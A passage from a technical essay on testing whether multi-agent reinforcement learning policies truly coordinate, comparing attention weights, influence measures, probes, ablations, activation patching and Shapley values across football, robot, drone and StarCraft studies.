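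A second study, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), gave the players realistic humanoid bodies and switched contact on. The researchers moved one object at a time to a random place on the pitch. These players had memory, so the researchers measured the divergence only on the first step of a game.

| | After about 5 hours of training | After 80 billion steps |
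|---|---|---|
| Ball's influence compared with the teammate's | 40 times | Less than 5 times |
| Ball's influence compared with either opponent's | 700 times | About 10 times |

The players spread out during the same period. Early in training, both teammates often crowded around the ball. By the end, when at least one of them was within 2 metres of it, the other was usually farther away. But this spreading can't have directly affected the measured influence. Games start with players in random positions, so the early and late policies faced the same range of distances. The later policy must therefore respond differently to similar scenes.

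However, opponents' influence also grew. Relative to the ball, the teammate's influence grew at least 8-fold and each opponent's about 70-fold, so the teammate went from having 17.5 times an opponent's influence to roughly twice as much. These figures are good evidence that players learned to take account of one another, but they would also fit players who had mainly learned to get past opponents and avoid collisions.

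The humanoid players also show that an attention plot can omit the object with the most influence on the players' actions, in this case the ball. Their policy uses attention over pairs of other players, so the ball has no attention weight of its own. It still helps determine the weights, and the later layers receive information about it directly.

### Passing to a teammate on either wing

Both studies had more specific evidence of coordination. In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues set up a scene in which one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. They ran 100 episodes for each side. At 5 billion training steps, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate was. There were 0 successful passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with it on the other, and 100 and 90 interceptions, respectively. At 80 billion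 steps, there were 76 and 56 successful passes, and 24 and 27 interceptions.

The humanoid study used a similar scene and calculated a pass-value correlation. The players' critics estimate how likely the team is to score, and the correlation measures whether those estimates are higher when the ball travels towards the receiver's wing than when it travels towards the other wing. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training. By the end, it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both the passer and the receiver.

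Distance cannot explain this result, because the receiver was equally likely to start on either wing, at about the same distance. The correlation also concerns something the teammates share, since both earn the reward for a goal. But the correlation comes from the critic, which does not choose actions.

Liu and colleagues also scored the actions themselves. A forward kick counted as 1 if the ball went towards the receiver's side and 0 if it went towards the other side. Backward kicks, and kicks where a defender touched the ball first, counted as 0.5. The average was below 0.5 early in training and reached 0.6 by the end, which is a modest preference for the receiver's side. Out of 100 kicks, that could mean 60 towards the receiver's side and 40 towards the other, or 20 towards the receiver's side and 80 that counted as neutral.

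### Crossing distance with partnership

The football studies did not compare attention with influence on the action. A crossed test can do this with four scenes, in which another agent is near or far and is a partner or a bystander, while everything else stays the same. In each scene, we record the attention weight on that agent. We then change where it is heading, without moving it, and measure the resulting divergence in the policy. The numbers below are invented.

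| Other agent | Attention weight | Policy divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Near partner | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Near bystander | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Far partner | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Far bystander | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The main effect of distance is the average of the two near scenes minus the average of the two far ones. For attention, it is

$$\frac{0.60+0.55}{2} - \frac{0.20+0.15}{2} = 0.40.$$

The main effect of partnership compares partners with bystanders in the same way:

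$$\frac{0.60+0.20}{2} - \frac{0.55+0.15}{2} = 0.05.$$

For policy divergence, the effect of distance is $0.17 - 0.13 = 0.04$, and the effect of partnership is $0.275 - 0.025 = 0.25$.

Attention in this example depends almost entirely on proximity, while the action depends mainly on the partner. The near bystander gets nearly three times the far partner's attention but has less than a sixth of its influence on the action. Someone who saw only the attention weights would conclude that the policy had learned to track nearby agents. The two measures can differ this way because the value vectors or the agent's memory can carry the partner's goal even when distance determines the weights.

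Main effects can hide an interaction, in which partnership matters more at one distance than at another. Here the partner's divergence exceeds the bystander's by 0.26 when near and 0.24 when far, so there is hardly any interaction. If the differences had been 0.50 and 0, the main effect would still have been 0.25, but the policy would have depended on partners only at close range. With real data, we would repeat the test over many scenes and several training seeds. KL divergence is never negative, so small random differences can only raise its average. The far bystander gives a rough idea of how high that average can be when an agent has little effect on the policy.

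### Influence without cooperation

A large effect of partnership on the action doesn't prove cooperation, because collision avoidance can also produce a large effect. If a robot swerves with probability 0.9 when another robot is coming straight at it, and 0.1 when the other is about to turn away, the KL divergence is 1.76. This is almost six times the largest value in the invented table, even though the robots may have no task in common.

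*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets this kind of dependence as a sign of danger. Each agent's policy takes the average action of its neighbours as an input. The method replaces that average with one neighbour's action and calculates the KL divergence between the original and resulting policies. According to the paper, a large value "implies a large potential threat of this interaction."

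To show cooperation, we need evidence that an agent's action depends on what its partner is trying to do or likely to do, not only on the partner's position and motion. We also need evidence that this dependence helps the team do better.

Measures of social influence come closer to the first requirement, because they change a partner's action instead of its position. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. The influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$ is

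$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big),$$

where $s_j$ is what $j$ observes, $a_k$ is the action $k$ took, and $\tilde a_k$ runs over the actions it could have taken. The formula compares $j$'s response to the real action with its average response to all the possibilities. If $k$ is equally likely to go left or right, and $j$ goes the same way 90% of the time, the average response is an even split and the influence is 0.37. If $j$ ignores $k$, the influence is zero.

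In one game, agents collected apples and had to clean a river to make more apples grow. One agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off, a second agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and the second agent's action probabilities changed. The second agent was therefore responding to what the first one's movement revealed, which is better evidence of coordination than a response to the distance between the two agents.

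Agents trained with this reward earned more as a group in both games tested. But Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent could influence others in ways that are not cooperative. They argue that messages are safer than actions because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore a message that doesn't help it. This argument doesn't extend to the team's reward, since a teammate may lose an apple when a message helps the listener reach it first.

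### Messages that no one uses

An agent's behaviour can also contain information about its plans that its partner never uses. Lowe and colleagues call it positive signaling when an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, and positive listening when messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs, where each agent could send a message before both acted. The messages predicted the sender's next action, as if the sender were announcing its plans.

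In games with two actions per player, the researchers tried every possible message and found that the choice of message barely changed the listener's action probabilities in 89% of games. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9%. The researchers then retrained the agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, which made communication impossible. The relationship between messages and actions was about as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202.

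The relationship arose because the network used the same layers to produce the message and the action, so inputs that led to different actions also tended to lead to different messages. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, since the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about equally well.

In the study, the listeners' networks gave messages input weights about as large as those for the payoffs, even though the messages barely affected the listeners' actions. Large weights therefore did not show that a listener used the messages, although weights of zero would have proved that it could not use them. Likewise, a large attention weight on a partner's token does not show that the policy uses that token.

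### Looking for a partner's intent in memory

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a partner's goal, from a policy's internal state. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each job from their cooking agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data. Their predictions improved as the agent gained experience with its partner.

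The agent with the most information about its partners' speeds in memory had trained with many partners and could choose its partner's job. An agent that had met just as many partners but could not choose their jobs had much less of this information, less even than an agent that had trained with only one partner. The policy therefore seems to store information about a partner mainly when it can use it. The first agent's choices support this, since it tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

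Without evidence from behaviour, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small grid with three corridors, where two agents have private goals and lose reward if they collide. A probe predicted from one agent's memory which corridor the other would take. Its F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start, about the level of chance, to 0.903 by step five.

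The author then added the probe's direction for each corridor to the agent's memory, as if the agent expected its partner there. The action probabilities shifted slightly, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. The shift was larger than that from a random vector for only one of the three corridors, where it was 1.35 times as large. The author suggests that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor may differ from the one the policy uses to choose actions. The agent may also not have needed the information.

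The probe could have relied on the partner's position rather than its intent, because the partner may already be close to its corridor by step five. We could check this by training a second probe on positions only. The author also raises the concern that both agents used the same network, so the probe might detect what the network would do in the partner's place rather than anything inferred from watching the partner.

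In the 2021 football study by Liu and colleagues, a linear probe on the player's memory predicted whether that player was closest to the ball with a balanced accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a linear probe on recent observations. This information is useful for dividing up work and was much easier to read from the memory, but the result doesn't show that the player acted on it.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) avoids part of this problem by building policies that estimate a set of human-readable concepts and then act on them. A researcher can change one concept and observe the effect on the team without searching for the right direction in memory. According to the paper, such changes can reveal which facts about other agents drive coordination, and can expose "lazy agents" that leave the work to others. But developers have to choose the concepts before training,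 so the method can't explain an existing ordinary policy.

For an ordinary policy, we could compare two histories in which the partner ends up in the same place, at the same speed and heading, but its earlier movements suggest different goals. If the agent acts differently in the two cases, the difference cannot be due to the partner's distance or the current risk of collision.

### Whether the team gains

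Influence measures usually ignore whether anyone benefits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward used by Jaques and colleagues counts an agent's effect on others whether or not it helps them. *MAGIC* (2026) takes benefit into account. During training, it predicts two futures that differ only in one agent's action and measures how much the situations of that agent's teammates differ between them. A gate then adjusts this score according to whether the team is doing better than expected, and the adjusted score becomes a reward.

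We can run a similar check on a trained policy by playing the same scene twice. The first time, the agent observes its partner's real goal or the movements that reveal it. The second time, we edit the observation so that the partner appears to have a different goal, while the partner keeps pursuing its real one. If the team gets less reward the second time, the agent's dependence on its partner's goal was useful. Collisions can also lower the reward, so we should count them separately.

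A high team reward does not show how much agents depend on each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, counted how often one player's action in Overcooked made possible a later action by the other, such as leaving an onion on a counter for the other to cook. They counted only exchanges that contributed to a finished soup and did not just pass an object back and forth. In a kitchen where each player could cook alone, they paired each of two agents with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned 120 points. One pair averaged 10.23 of these exchanges, and the other averaged 1.82.

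With human partners, reward was a good measure of cooperation only when the kitchen forced the players to work together. Its correlation with useful exchanges was 0.81 in that case and 0.19 when cooperation was optional. Biswas and colleagues also paired four agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for them. Two agents never used the onions, and the other two ignored 76% and 89% of them. One of these last two still had the highest reward of the four, at 43 points, while averaging less than one useful exchange per game.

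## Removing agents or attention from a trained policy

An ablation removes or neutralises an input or a part of a network to see what changes. Scene interventions show which facts about a partner affect the policy, and ablations can also show which parts of the network that effect depends on. But most ablations remove several things at once, so their results are easy to over-interpret.

Suppose a robot is equally far from its partner and a bystander, and its policy is one of two simple kinds. A proximity policy responds only to where other robots are. A coordinating policy also responds to the partner's goal, through its attention weights. The table shows what we would expect from each.

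| Ablation | What it tests | Proximity policy | Coordinating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank one robot's token | Whether the action depends on anything about that robot | Same effect for partner and bystander | Larger effect for the partner |
| Mask attention to one robot | Whether its information reaches the action through this attention link | Same effect for both | Larger effect for the partner |
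| Make all weights equal | Whether it matters that the weights differ | More collisions | Worse at the joint task |
| Replace the weights with a distance kernel | Whether the weights add anything useful to distance | No change | Worse at the joint task |
| Shuffle the weights between partner and bystander | Whether it matters who gets which weight | No change, since their weights are equal | The action changes |
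| Remove one attention head | Whether the policy needs that head | More collisions | For some heads, worse at the joint task without more collisions |
| Patch in weights from a scene where the partner has another goal | Whether the goal affects the action through the weights | No change | The action shifts towards the one in the other scene |

### Blanking or masking one agent

Occlusion blanks one entity token and measures the change in the policy's output. Researchers have applied it to StarCraft units, and some driving studies similarly delete whole road users.

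Suppose the partner stands two metres to the robot's left. The proximity policy goes right to avoid a collision, and the coordinating policy goes right to leave an object on the left for its partner, each with probability 0.9. After we blank the partner's token, both go right with probability 0.5, so the KL divergence between the new and original action distributions is 0.51 in either case. Blanking shows that the partner affects both policies, but it cannot distinguish proximity from coordination because it removes the partner's position and role together.

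Changing only part of the partner's token is more informative than blanking all of it. If we keep the partner's position but replace its goal with goals from other scenes, the proximity policy still goes right with probability 0.9, but the coordinating policy's probability changes. This works only if the input lists the goal separately. If the policy has to infer the goal from the partner's movement, we can hide the goal only by hiding the partner's velocity, which also matters for avoiding collisions.

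In the velocity test in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, two teams of two drones had swapped goals, so the teams were flying towards each other. Setting all relative velocities to zero hid the risk of collision, but it also hid a clue to which drones belonged to which team, so either could explain a change in attention. The test measured only the attention weights, so we also don't know whether the drones would have flown differently.

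Masking leaves the token in the input but sets its attention weight to zero and rescales the others. In the earlier softmax example, three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we mask the first neighbour, the other two get 0.73 and 0.27. If we instead blank it by filling its token with zeros, its score becomes 0 (assuming the key has no constant term), and the empty token still gets a weight of 0.21. Blanking and masking the same neighbour can therefore change the action differently.

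Masking also leaves other routes by which information about the partner can reach the action, such as the agent's memory or a third robot's token. If blanking has a much larger effect than masking, the policy may be using one of these routes.

Either test needs a comparison. *VAttnPO* (2026), a study of a network that answers questions about images, ranked tokens by how much attention they paid to the relevant part of the image. It then masked equal-sized sets of high-ranked, low-ranked, random and position-matched tokens. Even after matching for average position, attention rank distinguished tokens with larger effects from those with smaller effects. For a robot, we could mask the neighbour with the highest attention weight and, separately, a neighbour at the same distance with a lower weight. If the two masks have the same effect, the weight is no better than distance as a guide to influence.

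### Changing the weights but keeping the agents

Making all attention weights equal keeps every agent's information in the average and removes only the selection. A drop in performance shows that selection matters, but the policy could be selecting agents by proximity or for coordination. To tell which, we have to look at what went wrong, such as whether the robots collided more or failed more handovers.

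Replacing the learned attention weights with a distance kernel tests the proximity explanation more directly. We fit the kernel to the policy's attention weights in some runs, then substitute it in others, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The test is most useful in scenes where a bystander is closer than the partner. If the team does equally well with the kernel in those scenes, the learned attention weights probably contributed nothing useful beyond distance, though the policy could still coordinate through its value vectors.

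If performance falls, the Gaussian kernel may have the wrong shape. In the drone swarm that Zhou and colleagues studied, attention peaked at short range and again near the spacing the drones were supposed to keep. A Gaussian kernel has only one peak, so it would fit these weights badly even if distance explained all of them. Using the policy's average attention weight at each distance instead would avoid this problem.

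Shuffling the attention weights keeps their values but changes which neighbour receives each one. If we shuffle among all neighbours, a policy that attends by proximity can fail too, because a distant robot may receive the weight meant for a close one. Shuffling only among robots at similar distances avoids this.

Shuffling attention to random locations also helps separate the effect of where attention goes from the effect of how concentrated it is. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied networks that generate internal vectors before answering questions about images. It removed these vectors and changed only how the network divided its attention over the image when it answered, using either the attention pattern from the removed step or an equally concentrated pattern at random locations. Changing the attention affected the answers, but the network's own locations had no reliable advantage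 over random ones. A robot policy might likewise do better with concentrated attention whether or not that attention goes to its partner.

### Removing heads and patching activations

Removing an attention head tests whether the policy needs that head's output. If one head's attention weights follow distance and another's follow the partner, removing each head separately could show whether they serve different functions. But a head whose weights follow distance can still carry the partner's goal in its value vectors, so a loss of coordination after removing it doesn't prove that its weights depend on partnership.

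Activation patching replaces an internal vector with a realistic alternative instead of removing it, by copying the vector from a run on a source scene into a run on a target scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this method to robot policies that follow written instructions. If $a_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of turning left, the effect is

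$$M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{source}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{target}}).$$

Each layer and position needs its own run, so an exhaustive search through a large network is expensive.

To separate proximity from coordination, we can compare two scenes that differ only in the partner's goal. If attention depends only on distance, the attention weights are the same in both scenes, and copying them from one to the other changes nothing. We can then copy the value vectors to check whether the goal affects the action through them. This second test matters because a policy's internal vectors can change with little change in its attention. *STAR* (2026), for example, steers a robot policy by changing its internal vectors, but the attention maps looked similar in the three layers shown, and the share of attention on the task object stayed close to normal.

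But patching weights and values separately can miss how they work together. Suppose the partner has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0 in the target scene, and a weight of 0.6 and a value of 1 in the source scene. The contribution to the blend is the weight times the value:

| Patched from the source scene | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| Weight only | 0.6 × 0 = 0 |
| Value only | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
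| Both | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Patching the weight alone makes it look irrelevant. With the new value in place, however, the new weight triples the contribution.

This concern is practical as well as theoretical. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested such predicted interactions in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both places together made the interaction over ten times more visible than patching them one at a time. The choice of scenes and output measure can also change the result. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore recommends treating patching as evidence about a particular setup, not as a complete explanation of how a model works.

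### Ablating a policy or training a new one

Researchers also use "ablation" to mean training a new policy without some component. Training a policy without attention tests whether it can learn to do as well some other way, whereas removing attention from a trained policy tests whether that policy depends on it.

Removing learned attention after training can have a different effect from training without it. A trained policy may fail when we equalise its attention weights because its later layers were trained with the original ones, even though a policy trained with equal weights from the start does well. The opposite can happen when the attention is in a critic. Removing it from a trained team changes nothing, because the critic is used only during training, but teams trained without learned attention did worse in Iqbal and Sha's Rover-Tower task.

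*Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) compared learned and equal attention weights in agents that set train prices. The agents with equal weights learned more slowly. According to the paper, their other layers compensated by putting the relevant context directly into the vectors that attention combines. The other layers cannot adjust this way if we equalise the weights only after training.

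The same issue affects the crowd-navigation results of Chen and colleagues, who trained a separate policy for each type of weight. The distance kernel and SARL's learned attention had almost the same average success rate, though the kernel was ahead by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points in three crowds and behind by 2.6 and 6.0 points in the other two. The kernel's successful trips averaged 11.5 seconds, compared with 12.6 for SARL's attention. Each policy's other layers had learned to work with its own weights, so the similar average success rates do not show that SARL's attention was a distance kernel.

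Training with altered attention can still rule out simple explanations. Jeon and colleagues compared their method with other StarCraft policies, some of which had nearly uniform attention. To fix this, they trained with a lower softmax temperature, which concentrates the attention weights. The resulting policies did not match their method's performance, and very low temperatures made performance worse. More concentrated attention alone therefore does not explain the method's advantage.

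*Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ways of choosing which neighbours an agent uses in traffic networks. Random masks severely reduced performance, while learned masks did better than using every neighbour. The choice of neighbours therefore mattered, but a mask that had learned to keep the closest ones could also beat a random mask.

### Cross-agent attention in MAWAM

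*MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from robot manipulation. Its network controls a team of robots together, generating each robot's next 24 steps of movement and predicting what that robot's cameras will show. Cross-agent attention lets each robot's tokens use information from its teammates' tokens.

| Task | With cross-agent attention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry bag, two real robots | 53.3% | 36.7% |
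| Towel folding, two real robots | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Umbrella handover, two real robots | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Shoe relay, four simulated arms | 95% | 39% |
| Placing food, two simulated arms | 78% | 54% |
| Passing a shoe, two simulated arms | 100% | 83% |
| Aligning a camera, three simulated arms | 100% | 99% |
| Lifting a barrier, two simulated arms | 100% | 99% |

Without cross-agent attention, mean success on the real robots fell from 67.8% to 52.2%. With 30 trials per task, this difference is a little over twice its standard error. Fan and colleagues used the same demonstrations and training budget for both versions, so they seem to have trained the one without cross-agent attention separately.

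The results show that a channel between robots is useful, especially for handovers, but not what any attention weight means. In the relay, for example, the arm about to receive the shoe is next to the arm holding it. Removing attention would therefore take a useful channel away from a policy that always attended to the nearest arm, as well as from one that identified the giver by its role.

The size of the drop doesn't identify a coordination mechanism either. MAWAM learns to control one robot at a time before it trains on teams. Skipping the single-robot stage reduced success in the relay to 34%, slightly lower than removing cross-agent attention did, even though that stage involves no teammates.

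Fan and colleagues also ran tests that changed a teammate's behaviour or the robots' roles. In one, they held the giving arm still for 16 steps after it released the shoe. The receiving arm started a median of 12 steps later than usual with cross-agent attention and 6 steps later without it. This is better evidence that cross-agent attention carries information about a teammate's timing. The delay may still not reflect cooperation, since the receiving arm could be waiting for the other arm to get out of its way.

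In another test, swapping the robots' role labels while leaving the observations and controls unchanged reduced success to 0% on both tasks tested. The policy clearly used the labels, but each robot's own label also specifies its job, so the robots could have failed by attempting the wrong jobs even if they ignored each other's roles.

### Early tests on Atari games

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built agents for single-player Atari games that receive visual information only through four attention heads. Each head divides its weight among 540 positions on the screen. To test whether a trained agent used the positions with high weights, they set every weight below a certain fraction of the head's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest.

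The study found no degradation in play for thresholds up to a tenth of the maximum. At that threshold, scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The uncertainties ranged from 11 to 29 percentage points, so a moderate loss in some games is possible.

Removing every attention weight below a tenth of the largest can be a demanding test when there are hundreds of positions. If 500 of them had a weight of 0.001 each, they would together hold half of the attention. In a small team, the test may remove nothing, because all the weights can be above the threshold. The test also doesn't show why the large weights are large, since a policy that attended only to its nearest neighbours could pass it easily.

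Mott and colleagues also trained new agents whose queries could not depend on memory. These agents did worse in six of seven games, but in Seaquest an agent with fixed queries scored 1,436% of the human level, compared with 28% for the ordinary agent. Elsewhere they report 547% for the ordinary agent in Seaquest, possibly with different training. Because the same design can produce such different scores, one training run per version is weak evidence about what a component does.

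A few months later, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network. It found 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with additional experimental evidence, and none of those three was among the nine based on attention maps.

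Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of a game and examining several kinds of saliency map for a trained agent. In Breakout, players can break a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when they moved or reflected the bricks. It did not, and instead depended strongly on where the tunnel was on the screen.

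Their second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often highly salient. They altered the score in four ways. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, which showed that it depended on the score, but the saliency patterns stayed similar and did not show how.

The third test is the most relevant to proximity. In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient to the researchers, who hypothesised that the agent had learned to identify close enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was nearly −0.3 for two of the five enemies and close to zero or slightly positive for the other three. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04, so the proximity explanation failed even though it had looked convincing.

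Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They also warned about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things. For example, blanking a partner's whole token to test the importance of its role is a fat-hand intervention.

Later work has combined saliency with behavioural tests more systematically. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. They measured "attention" by summing saliency over each object, not by using softmax weights. Agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C or PPO.

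Changing the bricks' colour made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely at some stages of training, but largely did not affect the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and wall had no measurable effect on any agent. These results are good evidence that the saliency scores reflected a real dependence. Because the bricks kept their positions, the failures also show that the vulnerable agents depended on the bricks' appearance.

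### How ablations can mislead

A blanked input may be unlike anything the policy received in training. Many robot policies represent a neighbour by its position relative to the agent, so a token of zeros describes a neighbour in the same place as the agent. The policy might swerve to avoid a collision, and we would record a large effect for a distant teammate that it normally ignores. Substituting tokens from other scenes is usually safer. Masking may also be safe if the policy trained with teams of different sizes, where some neighbours were missing.

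MAWAM shows how much the method of removal can matter. Fan and colleagues tested whether the trained network needs to finish its predictions of future camera views. When they deleted the tokens for these views, success in the four-arm relay fell from 95% to 0%. When they kept the tokens but left them as random noise, success was 98%. The network had never trained without these tokens, and it seems to use them to work out the team's actions even when they contain no finished picture. The deletion test alone would wrongly suggest that the robots rely on an accurate picture of the future.

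Other parts of a network can hide a component's importance. For example, a policy with memory may act the same when we blank a partner for a single step, because its memory may already contain what the partner did a moment earlier. Blanking the partner for the whole episode tests whether the policy can do without that information.

An ablation's effect on one action can also differ from its effect on the whole episode. If an ablation adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, the action probabilities barely change, but the chance of at least one such mistake over 200 independent steps is 87%. Conversely, an ablation could greatly change a robot's action by making it go around a table on the left instead of the right, without delaying its arrival.

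Over a whole episode, teammates also react. If blanking a partner makes one robot miss its object, another robot may collect it, leaving the team's reward unchanged. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses this problem for teams of language-model agents, where removing one agent's action can change what later agents observe. The paper separates the size of that change from its effect on the reward. For robots, we could first measure the immediate change in one agent's policy, then replay the episode with its teammates' actions fixed, and finally let all the agents react. The fixed replay is most reliable over short periods because replayed teammates can behave strangely once the scene has changed.

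Removing an agent from the world is different from removing it from another agent's input. In Zhou and colleagues' exploration test, the six drones left after two failures covered 98.2% of the area, slightly more than the 97.7% covered by all eight when none failed. The remaining drones had spread out to replace the missing ones, so the coverage figure doesn't show what the missing drones had contributed. When a whole group of four dropped out, coverage was 91.1%.

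### Two teammates with the same information

Suppose two teammates both know which of two doors is open, and each signals the answer to a robot. The robot chooses the correct door if it receives either signal. Without a signal, it guesses and is right half the time. Removing one teammate doesn't affect the robot's choice because the other still signals the answer, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the robot depends on neither.

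The first score that Kailas and colleagues used to evaluate explanations partly addresses this problem, because it rewards links that are sufficient to reproduce the policy's output as well as links that are necessary for it. In this example, A is sufficient but not necessary, and an irrelevant teammate would be neither. Testing sufficiency can therefore distinguish A from an irrelevant teammate when removing one teammate at a time can't.

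The Shapley value divides credit by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which we could add the agents. Let $v(S)$ be the value of having the group $S$ available, with $n$ agents in total. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all agents. The bracket is what $i$ adds to group $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$.

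In the door example, let the value be 1 if the robot receives a signal and 0 if it has to guess. Whichever of A and B we add first contributes 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a share of one half, and the shares add up to the full value of the signal.

The Shapley value does not reveal that the signals were redundant, however. The same shares can come from quite different arrangements:

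| What the robot needs | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each signal supplies half the value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both signals together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The losses are more useful than the shares to an engineer who wants to know whether the team can survive a failure. The robot can do without either teammate in the first case, but it needs both in the last.

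Shapley values also require a lot of computation for large teams. An exact calculation uses 64 combinations for six neighbours and more than a million for 20. Many of these combinations may be unlike the scenes the policy trained on. Practical methods usually sample some of them or use a simpler model.

Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and found that distance and rank by distance dominated the predictions of their drones' attention. The two overlap almost as much as the two door signals do, since the closest neighbour always ranks first. SHAP can divide credit between them without establishing which one the policy uses. The researchers also applied it to a model they had fitted to the attention weights, not to the policy itself.

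Redundancy also makes attention weights harder to interpret. If A and B send the robot identical value vectors, the blend doesn't depend on how the policy splits a given amount of attention between them. The policy could use distance to decide which teammate gets more weight and still depend on the signal to choose a door. Proximity would then determine the weights, even though the robot uses them to collect information that its teammates share for a joint task.

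## Separating roles from formation in a StarCraft experiment

Comparing the effects of role and position on attention requires measuring both in the same policies. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) did this with teams of three StarCraft units. It is a useful first test, but its main score for role-specific attention depends mostly on three uninformative zeros.

### Three roles and five networks

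Each unit on the team has a different job. The Strike unit is a Marine, which does damage from a distance. The Vanguard is a Marauder, a tougher unit that fights at the front. The Support unit is a Medivac, which heals nearby allies, according to the description of the same units in *MUTE* (2026). A Medivac has to stay close to the units it heals, so role and distance are linked from the start.

An agent's observation contains one token for itself, one for each ally, and others for enemies and zones of the map. Hong added a role label to the agent's own token and each ally's. In the full network, a self-attention block first lets the two ally tokens exchange information. A cross-attention layer then computes a query from the agent's own token and uses it to divide attention between the two allies. The action depends on the resulting blend, similar blends for enemies and zones, and the agent's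 own token.

Hong trained five versions with five seeds each. The flat networks have no attention and receive the whole observation as one list of numbers.

| Version | Attention | Role labels | Policies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Self-attention and cross-attention | Yes | One per role | 79.4% |
| No self-attention | Cross-attention only | Yes | One per role | 65.6% |
| No roles | Self-attention and cross-attention | No | One shared by all | 65.4% |
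| Flat with labels | None | Yes | One per role | 48.0% |
| Flat | None | No | One per role | 46.4% |

Each agent's reward was 80% individual and 20% a team average, so attending to an ally could also help an agent earn its individual reward. A Marine, for example, benefits from knowing where its healer is.

Hong tested four predictions based on the purpose of each role. Attention should be more concentrated by role than in a flat network, removing the labels should reduce performance by more than 5 percentage points, the Vanguard should respond most to changes in formation, and the Strike unit should attend more to Support than to the Vanguard. Hong counted three predictions as confirmed and the one about formation as a tie.

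### The role-routing matrix

The role-routing matrix shows how much attention each role gives to each of the others. If agent $i$ has role $\rho$, and $S_\sigma$ is the set of allies with role $\sigma$, the entry is

$$M_{\rho\sigma} = \frac{1}{|S_\sigma|}\sum_{j \in S_\sigma} \alpha_{ij}.$$

The diagonal is zero because a team of three has only one unit of each role. These are the averages for the full network:

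| Attending unit | To Strike | To Vanguard | To Support | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.072 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 | – | 0.435 | 0.203 |
| Support | 0.633 | 0.367 | – | 0.200 |

Hong concludes that the Strike unit favours its healer, as predicted, and that the other two favour the unit that does the damage. But given the variation between seeds, none of the three preferences is clearly different from an even split. The Strike unit's weight on Support is 0.027 above an even split, with a standard error of 0.032. The Vanguard's preference is 0.065 (standard error 0.091), and the Support unit's is 0.133 (standard error 0.089).

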